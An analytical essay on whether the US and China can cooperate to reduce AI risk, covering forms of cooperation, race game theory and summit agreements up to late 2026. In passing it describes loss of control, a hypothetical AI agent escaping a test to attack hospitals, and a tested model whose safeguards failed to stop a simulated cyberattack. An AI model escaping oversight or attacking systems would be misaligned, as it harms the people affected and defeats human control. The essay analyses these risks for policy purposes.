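# Can countries cooperate to reduce AI risk, and what leverage do Western countries have?

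## What would cooperation on AI risk involve, and who would have to take part?

International cooperation on AI risk covers anything states do together to lower the chance of very large harm from AI. Most of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models, nearly all of them in the United States and China. In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a government dialogue on AI risk, two years after a first official meeting in Geneva achieved little.

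Cooperation on AI risk can mean anything from officials sharing what they know about testing models to a treaty that stops companies from training stronger ones. A government could welcome sharing knowledge about testing but refuse the treaty, so it helps to consider each possible step separately.

### The harms at issue

Catastrophic AI risk usually refers to misuse, loss of control or military accident.

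The risk with the most evidence is misuse, in which a criminal group or a state uses a capable model to break into computer systems or to get help with a biological weapon. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws, and that it would not release the model publicly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls that announcement the turning point in the push to restart US-China talks.

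Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Developers train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and their tests can miss unintended behaviour. Researchers disagree widely about how likely loss of control is to end in catastrophe.

A military AI tool that misreads a radar picture, or acts faster than officers can check it, could start a clash or make one worse, even without malice or a runaway system. China's military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for a larger US lead.

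All of these harms cross borders. Singer (2026) argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that, for misuse, it does not matter whether a company built the model in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Cyberattacks travel over shared networks, and pathogens travel with people.

Openly released models add to the problem. Many Chinese developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download the model, run it and strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall it afterwards. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes this as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that in early 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed models by only about four months.

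In July 2026, UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One task was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is evidence of a danger to small, poorly protected organisations, but much weaker evidence of a danger to well-guarded ones such as banks.

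### Forms of cooperation, from the least demanding to the most

Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, matters more as the demands rise.

| Form of cooperation | What a state gives up | Need for verification |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information on risks and safeguards | A little secrecy | None |
| Incident hotlines | The option of staying silent about its own accidents | Very little |
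| Shared testing standards | Freedom to let companies release untested models | Some, mostly for unreleased models |
| Keeping dangerous models from non-state groups | Open release of the most capable models | Some, mostly for security against theft |
| Agreed limits on the pace of development | Military and commercial gains it could have had sooner | Heavy |
| A halt | All further progress at the frontier while the halt lasts | Heaviest |

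MacCarthy and Schonander want the new dialogue to stay in the top row. Each government would describe how it assesses and reduces a short list of technical risks, and neither would make its own conduct depend on the other's. Neither would promise anything, so there would be nothing to verify. Their model is the 2024 statement in which Xi and President Joe Biden both affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. They argue that each side already favoured that policy and that the two negotiated only when and how to say so.

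Even exchanging information is risky, since a good description of a danger can also serve as instructions for causing it. Singer thinks the two sides should discuss how to organise red teams, which are groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave, without sharing the prompts those teams use to draw out sensitive data or the specialist biology that developers feed into models.

A hotline is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting anyone's capability. If an AI agent broke out of a test in one country and started attacking hospitals in the other, a quick call could keep the victim from treating it as an act of war. A government could break its word by not calling, and the other side might never find out, but the other side would have given up no capability and would be no worse off than before. The industry analyst Paul Triolo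 has proposed a broader crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations. Red lines are promises about conduct, which raises the question of how each side would check that the other was keeping them. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines are too ambitious for now.

Singer compares shared testing standards to crash tests for cars, although AI tests are immature and a model can change after release. Outsiders can test a released model quickly, even without a treaty that gives them a right to inspect it. The US and British institutes did this with Kimi K3, publishing their results a week after its release. But outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only internally, because they don't have access to it.

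Keeping dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists is a form of nonproliferation, which means stopping a dangerous technology from spreading to more states or groups. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named this as a purpose of the 2026 dialogue. Both governments have an obvious interest in it, but the burden would be uneven. MacCarthy and Schonander note that China's models are almost all open because its companies want them embedded in products at home and abroad. Beijing would probably see pressure to close them as an attempt to hold back its industry. Washington also encourages open models. However, Anthropic reports that Chinese labs have started to keep their best models private, and if that continues, an agreement would require smaller concessions. It is easy to verify whether a company has published a model, but outsiders can't easily check whether it protects its unpublished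 models well enough from theft.

Limits on the pace of development are a form of arms control, meaning agreed limits between rivals on weapons that both have or could have. The aim, often called pacing, is to slow the growth of AI capability without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has suggested that talks should aim for some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Once such limits are agreed, a state can get ahead by cheating, secretly training a stronger model while its rival slows down. Each state therefore needs to know what is happening in the other's data centres, and treaty proposals are workable only if that is possible. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave arms control out of the dialogue entirely.

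A single violation would matter more under a halt, because a small hidden project that might gain its owner a few months under a speed limit could become the only frontier project in the world. Inspectors would also have to tell forbidden training from ordinary use, since much of the world's AI hardware would keep running unless the halt also banned the use of existing models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute, the computing power that trains and runs models, at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

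### Who has the models and the compute

Frontier AI development is highly concentrated in the United States and China. Every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, according to the index Epoch AI uses to compare capabilities. China is the only other serious contender. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that Stanford counted 50 US models and 30 Chinese ones. Poleg's chart of Epoch's data on notable models shows that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

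AI hardware is split far more unevenly between countries than AI models are. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18% for everyone else. By ownership rather than location, Chinese companies had just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, while five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) had 71%, by Epoch AI's calculation.

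China probably has access to more computing power than the ownership figure shows. The figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks may make up about a third of China's computing power, with a very wide margin of error. Chinese customers can also rent computing power in data centres abroad, which Epoch AI says US rules generally allow.

Estimates of the gap between the best US and Chinese models vary. On Epoch's index, the gap averaged seven months between 2023 and 2025, ranging from four to 14. In spring 2026, CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the next leading Chinese model, GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched a US model from the previous December. On cyber tasks, it matched a US model from February.

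Kimi K3, which came out in July, beat the newest US models in a test of front-end coding, the building of what users see on a website. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its conclusion on that result. A fellow at the American Enterprise Institute also wrote that China had caught up, as Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports. But when the government testers gave models 41 tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack, the strongest US models took full control of the target about 20 times on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

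Claims about the gap have since moved in both directions. In August, the developer of GLM-5.2 said its next model had beaten Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 on a major cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months.

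A 3% gap in performance is consistent with a lag of several months. In Epoch's comparison of open and closed models, a four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on an index where leading models score around 150. The best guess is that Chinese models trail by roughly four to nine months overall, though they are nearly level in some coding work and further behind in difficult cyberattacks. Most of these comparisons cover only public models, so they miss any that either side has not released.

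### Why a US-China agreement is necessary, and what it would leave out

The US lead over China is so small that few people think one country could impose limits alone. If US companies stopped for a year and Chinese companies kept their pace, the seven-month lead would be gone before the year was out. China might catch up a little more slowly than that. US officials and companies accuse Chinese labs of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Labs that learn from US models would slow down somewhat if those models stopped improving, but they would not stop. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both countries racing to build more powerful models even as they voice concern about them.

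Anthropic draws a different conclusion from the same numbers. It argues that a close race pushes companies to skip precautions, that tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months, and that safety talks with China go best when the US has such a lead. Anthropic sells frontier models and would gain commercially from weaker Chinese rivals, which is a reason to check its argument carefully but not to dismiss it. Even on this view, China has to take part in talks eventually.

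An agreement between the United States and China would not be enough. Singer calls it a foundation for everyone else, and notes that some of the most useful protections, such as better security at biological laboratories, have to be worldwide. Other countries hold 18% of compute, more than China does. That hardly matters for a hotline between Washington and Beijing, but it matters a great deal for a halt, which would push ambitious developers towards any country that had not signed.

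Each government would also have to bind its own companies. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three leading frontier labs in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. An agreement that covered only today's leading Chinese labs could be out of date within a year.

### "The West" is several actors

Western countries here include the United States, its European allies, and partners such as Japan, South Korea and Australia. They do not act as a single group. The United States has the frontier AI companies and most of the compute, while Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in supercomputing, now play what Epoch AI calls marginal roles in AI computing. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea also matter because their firms fill roles in the chip industry that others could not easily take over.

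Their interests diverge as well. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its two strongest models. It later lifted the restriction on one, but in July it still limited the other, Mythos 5, to approved US users, which appeared to exclude allies as well as China. In August Semafor, citing Reuters, reported that the White House was drafting plans to make countries side with either the US or China on AI. A government that wants to trade with both, or to host talks between them, has reason to resist such plans.

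These countries can use hard or soft power to bring others into an agreement. Hard power is influence through threats, payments or withholding things that others need. Refusing to sell advanced chips is hard power, and so is offering to sell them in return for a promise. Soft power is influence through persuasion, example, shared science and reputation, and it does not require a large share of the world's chips. For example, when the British and American institutes publish a test in which a Chinese model's safeguards fail, they give Moonshot and its regulators a reason to fix the problem.

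## When does it pay rival states to restrain themselves?

A government will hold back its own AI companies for long only if it believes that doing so serves its interests. At some levels of danger, but not all, the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. A promise to slow down is then unreliable unless something enforces it. Many people see the race as a prisoner's dilemma at every level of danger, so they doubt that restraint could ever serve a government's interests. A small example shows how the level of danger changes what each side gains by racing.

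### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two states each decide whether to race towards much more capable AI or to restrain themselves. The chance that a race between them ends in catastrophe is p.

- If both restrain themselves, each gets 40, the value of slower progress that they share.
- If both race, each gets 50 − 400p. The 50 is an even chance of a prize worth 100, and a catastrophe costs each state 400.
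- If only one races, it gets 100 − 320p and the other gets −320p. The lone racer takes the prize, but a catastrophe would still hit both. The expected loss is a fifth smaller because a state with nobody chasing it can take a little more care.

If its rival restrains itself, a state does better by racing when 100 − 320p is more than 40, which means p is below 0.1875. If its rival races, the state does better by racing too when 50 − 400p is more than −320p, which means p is below 0.625. A race leaves both states better off than mutual restraint only when 50 − 400p is more than 40, which means p is below 0.025.

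| Range of p | Example | Both restrain | Both race | Race alone | Restrain alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.025 | 0.01 | 40 | 46 | 96.8 | −3.2 | Both prefer a race |
| 0.025 to 0.1875 | 0.10 | 40 | 10 | 68 | −32 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.1875 to 0.625 | 0.30 | 40 | −70 | 4 | −96 | Assurance game |
| Above 0.625 | 0.70 | 40 | −230 | −124 | −224 | Restraint is best whatever the other does |

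At a 10% risk, both states would be much better off with mutual restraint (a payoff of 40 each) than with a race (10 each). They race anyway, because each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 68 instead of 40 if the rival holds back, and 10 instead of −32 if the rival races. An agreement in this range needs something that changes the payoffs, such as a threat or a reward.

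When p is 30%, neither state wants to race alone. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident that the other will also hold back. If it isn't confident, it races, since −70 is better than −96. At 30%, restraint is the better bet if a state thinks its rival is at least 42% likely to hold back. At 20%, that threshold rises to 89%. An agreement just inside this range is therefore possible in theory but would need very good verification, and inspections have drawbacks that can deter states.

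Each government acts on its own estimate of p. Suppose one puts the risk at 30% and the other at 10%. The second will race whatever the first does. The first can see this, so it races too, and ends up with a payoff it values at −70 when 40 was available. The less worried government decides the outcome for both, so Beijing's and Washington's beliefs about the risk matter as much as the risk itself.

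### How rivalry wears down safety

The example gives each state only two choices, but a developer can also race with more or less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

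The winning team's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the parameter μ is large, skill counts for more than cutting corners.

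Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
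| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams, and usually when there are fewer teams. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities makes it more dangerous. If everyone's capability is public, a team with a small lead cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while a team that doesn't know any team's capability, even its own, can't tell whether cutting precautions would help. But when skill and enmity both matter little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

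The knowledge in the model is about who is ahead, and the teams have no agreement to verify, so the result is not an argument against verification. The teams also cannot choose to stop, and the harm to a team from a disaster never exceeds what it would have gained by winning, which is a strange assumption if the disaster might be extinction.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the result about the number of teams. It models firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. The paper also finds that above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative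 expected value for them. Gul counts dozens of labs in China, so governments have reason to worry about competition at home as well as abroad.

### Does a bigger catastrophe stop a race?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND, is the closest published parallel to the worked example. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is less than half.

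Rival states face a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, where x is the slower country's chance of winning, A and B are the values of coming first and second, and c is the shared cost of acceleration. If it is smaller than c, they face a coordination game, in which mutual restraint is also stable. For instance, if coming first is worth 100 more than coming second and the slower country has a 20% chance of winning, a country that accelerates alone gains 30 on average, so mutual restraint is stable if the shared cost is above 30. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, similarly concludes that accumulating existential risks could create the conditions for cooperation.

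Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Tan considers a race already under way in which the winner takes nearly everything. Each state compares deploying its AI first with letting its rival go first. A catastrophe would harm it equally in either case, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe gives it no more reason to wait. Tan therefore expects that even serious accidents short of extinction would not stop the race, and suggests making developers liable for harm and sharing the winner's gains with the loser.

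The worked example shows where this result comes from. If a second racer added no danger, a state facing a racing rival would get 50 − 320p from racing and −320p from holding back, so it would race at any p. The game would still be an assurance game, though, because that depends on what happens when the rival holds back. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as a given, whereas Abraham and colleagues treat it as a choice. They disagree about whether the United States and China still have that choice, which algebra can't settle.

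### Three reasons to distrust simple race models

In a prisoner's dilemma that repeats with no known end, two states can sustain restraint if each threatens to race permanently once the other cheats. AGI complicates this because its arrival may end the game. Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. The threat of future racing is therefore weakest when AGI looks close, which is also when restraint would be most useful.

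Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, offer a more hopeful version. Two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the most capable model gets ahead of it. In the cooperative strategy, the leading firm slows or pauses so that its rival can catch up, and then both move at the speed of safety research. There are two cutoffs for the rate of disaster that a race brings:

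- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain permanent pacing.
- Above (1 − g)α, unrestrained racing is no longer stable.

Between the cutoffs, either outcome can happen. The speed of safety research, as a share of the fastest possible development, is g. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because firms that keep to its pace give up less growth. This gives governments a reason to fund it even before they have an agreement.

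Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that hides its progress can build a lead before its rival responds. If it can hide its progress for long enough, cheating becomes worthwhile in the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh's model is about firms, but they think it may also apply to the United States and China.

Even quick detection may not be enough when rivals distrust each other. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops cannot restart, and each firm suspects that its rival may never stop. Two rational firms race until disaster when trust is low and almost always stop when it is high. In between, either can happen, and better monitoring can at first make things worse because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop. The heads of two leading labs describe their own position similarly. Asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he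 would support a pause if every competitor paused, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

**Nobody can be sure of winning.** In January 2025, DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched some recent American ones, and many people in Washington concluded that the United States had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025) draw the opposite conclusion in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner with half a mile left might reasonably run against an opponent with ten miles to go, but two runners at the same starting line should agree to cancel the race. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint US-China frontier AI lab, so that both countries would get the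 strongest systems at the same time.

The analogy assumes that the runners can cancel the race together. If they can't, a close race leads the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* to cut their precautions. So when rivals are nearly even, an agreement is more valuable and failing to reach one is more dangerous.

The effect of a lead on the chances of agreement is less obvious. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and calculate how bad losing control would have to be before states paused. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas make a mutual pause stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. A state would pause while its rival raced only if that ratio were nearly nine. If one state is far enough ahead to have an 80% chance of winning, it would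 join a mutual pause almost regardless of how bad losing control would be, but the follower would join only once the ratio reached about three.

That is in tension with Anthropic's view that safety talks with China go best when the United States has a large lead. A lead might still help in ways the formulas leave out, for example by giving the leader time to work on safety. The paper's result also depends heavily on the 15% its authors chose, and two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

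**The first state to build AGI might not be able to dominate the others.** *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions the assumption that AGI would give its first owner a "decisive strategic advantage", or enough power to dominate everyone else. If progress comes in small steps, a rival slightly behind may still be able to defend itself. A determined state could steal the model, since AI companies can't yet keep out the best-resourced spies. A state that expected to be dominated permanently might sabotage or even bomb the leader's data centres. Very rapid self-improvement by AI is the most likely way to get a huge lead, but it would also make the developers more likely to lose control of the AI.

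On the usual view, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint against a racer 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma. In this argument, the risks lower the value of mutual racing to 1, and doubts about the prize lower the value of racing alone to 3. If a rival holds back, racing is then no longer better than restraint. Only the ranking of these payoffs is meaningful, but the size of the prize can matter a great deal. In the worked example, cutting the lone racer's prize from 100 to 60 lowers the risk at which the assurance game begins from 18.75% to 6.25%.

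Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that the winner of an AGI race would gain a decisive advantage, but argue that this makes racing worse. If AGI would bring military dominance, and states put their survival first, a state that is about to lose the race has a strong reason to start a war. Anyone who favors racing has to answer both objections, although they are partly in tension, because the less decisive the advantage is, the less reason states have to fight over it.

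### The case for racing

Supporters of racing can reply with the relative-gains argument that states care about their position as well as their welfare. A state may turn down a deal that benefits it if the deal benefits its rival more, or if cheating would put it ahead.

The worked example changes a lot if each state adds half of its lead over the other to its own payoff, or subtracts half of its deficit. The assurance game then starts at a risk of about 34%, and no level of danger makes restraint the best reply to a racing rival. If states cared only about the lead, the danger would not affect their choices at all, because a catastrophe hurts both equally. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that a growing lead could bring growing rewards, so that an AI 5% better might yield a 5% gain and one 10% better a 20% gain. They reply that this gives a country already well ahead a reason to race, but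 that two countries near a tie gain little from each extra push.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) roughly estimates how much states value winning. If winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperating, and the risk of catastrophe is at least 10%, breaking an agreement makes sense only for a state whose odds of winning are about three to one or better. The paper also estimates that winning could be worth 2 to 10 times as much as cooperating to a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. If winning is worth 10 times as much and losing is worth nothing, a one-in-nine chance of winning would be enough. The figure of 1.5 seems reasonable for governments that mostly want to keep what they have, but nobody has measured it.

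Fear of cheating is a separate problem that affects even states that don't want to dominate anyone. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, quotes two writers who raise it. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that arms control would be "extremely unstable" in a tight race, because either side could break out too easily. Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor comparison, because a country under nuclear attack can fire back, while a country that has kept its promise not to build AGI has nothing to retaliate with. Ash therefore thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

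The post replies that the necessary chance of doom depends on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the necessary chance is 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, it is 10%, and if 99 times as bad, 1%. This answers Ash's number well, but it doesn't remove the fear that a rival will cheat. A state that expects cheating should race even in an assurance game, and the post accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

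The last argument, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present but reject, is that a decisive lead is worth the risk because the alternative is worse. An authoritarian state with AGI might dominate the world permanently, and both Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first. Faster progress would also bring medical and economic benefits sooner and give safety researchers more capable systems to study.

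Fear of losing makes an agreement harder to reach, but not impossible. If being beaten lowers a state's payoff by an extra 100 in the worked example, the assurance game still begins at a risk of 18.75%. But at a risk of 30%, the state must be 68% sure that its rival will restrain itself, up from 42%.

The case for racing is strongest if the rival is certain to race whatever happens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do in that case, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. They argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun, citing low government investment, researchers moving between countries and the open release of many leading models. That evidence is weaker now that both countries are openly competing to build more powerful models. But they also argued that a state that races gives its rival a reason to race, and this is still true. A government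 that assumes its rival will race may therefore help cause it to do so.

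## What have governments agreed on AI risk so far?

Since 2023 governments have signed many statements on AI risk, but no agreement requires the United States or China to slow an AI project, stop one or let anyone inspect it. The two countries agreed on a statement about nuclear weapons in 2024. Since September 2026 they have also had a dialogue and a promised channel for reporting incidents.

### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

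The first global summit on AI safety met in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They promised to study the risks together and meet again, but accepted no limits on AI development. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models before release.

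Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the summit. The institutes, since renamed, tested Kimi K3 in 2026. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies voluntarily promised to publish safety policies and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a set threshold. They included Zhipu, now called Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2. China's government did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul.

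A week before Seoul, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for a day of talks on AI, which Biden and Xi had agreed to hold the previous November. They issued no joint statement and set no date for another round. The American officials wanted to discuss technical risks and also raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by a foreign ministry official responsible for North America, complained about US restrictions on Chinese AI and wanted the United Nations to take the lead on governance. The US had said beforehand that it would not negotiate over its technology controls, which were China's main complaint, so China had little reason to give the Americans the technical discussion they wanted.

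In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement has no legal force, and outsiders can't check whether either country is keeping to it. But it is specific enough that a government that handed the decision to a machine would clearly be breaking its word. Biden left office two months later, and official talks on AI risk lapsed until 2026.

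### Paris, New Delhi and the United Nations

About 60 countries and organisations, including China, France and India, signed the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and Britain declined, for nearly opposite reasons. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government thought the text was too vague about global governance and too weak on national security.

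Nearly 90 countries and organisations endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, this time including the United States, Britain and China. It was easier to sign because its commitments were voluntary and much of it was about spreading the benefits of AI. The head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

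In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it. The treaty protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it lets states exempt their national security activities. China has not signed it, so it does not restrain the US-China race.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies, neither of which deals with military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits without prescribing policy. When the Assembly approved the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups, with its first sessions planned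 for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

The UN Security Council can impose binding obligations, but the United States and China can each veto them. On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, briefed the Council's members on AI risk, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Xi arrived in the United States the same day for a summit with AI on the agenda.

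### From Beijing to Washington

That summit grew out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, where he and Xi agreed to start talks on AI. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society argues that Anthropic's Mythos had turned abstract talk about governance into a more concrete discussion of cyber vulnerabilities. In the same forum, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the visit "almost unfruitful" on the main disputes over science and technology but saw value in the new bodies for negotiating trade and investment.

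Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and US officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

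After the state visit, the US and Chinese governments each published an account of what the leaders had agreed: the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Point | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | AI |
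| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, not just for systems that surpass people. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. However, the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference has no practical effect, but it shows how differently the two governments can describe the same agreement.

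A separate Chinese account of the leaders' meeting went further. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes it as affirming that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries can jointly prevent misuse. The White House passage she quotes covers only the dialogue and the channel. China also announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum may matter more for AI accidents than the AI dialogue does, because officers, not trade negotiators, would have to respond to a military accident.

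Two days after the summit texts came out, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether Beijing had given up its broader approach to AI governance for the narrower American one. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

### Did the November exchange take place?

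Trump and Xi talked about AI in November, but by the start of December neither government had announced a separate session of the dialogue. On 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks were still due a week later.

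The US and Chinese leaders met on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips. Trump told NBC that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

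Bessent gave a more substantial account the next day, counting an agreement on military AI among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no such agreement. It reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's account, but it is an appeal by one leader and not a joint commitment.

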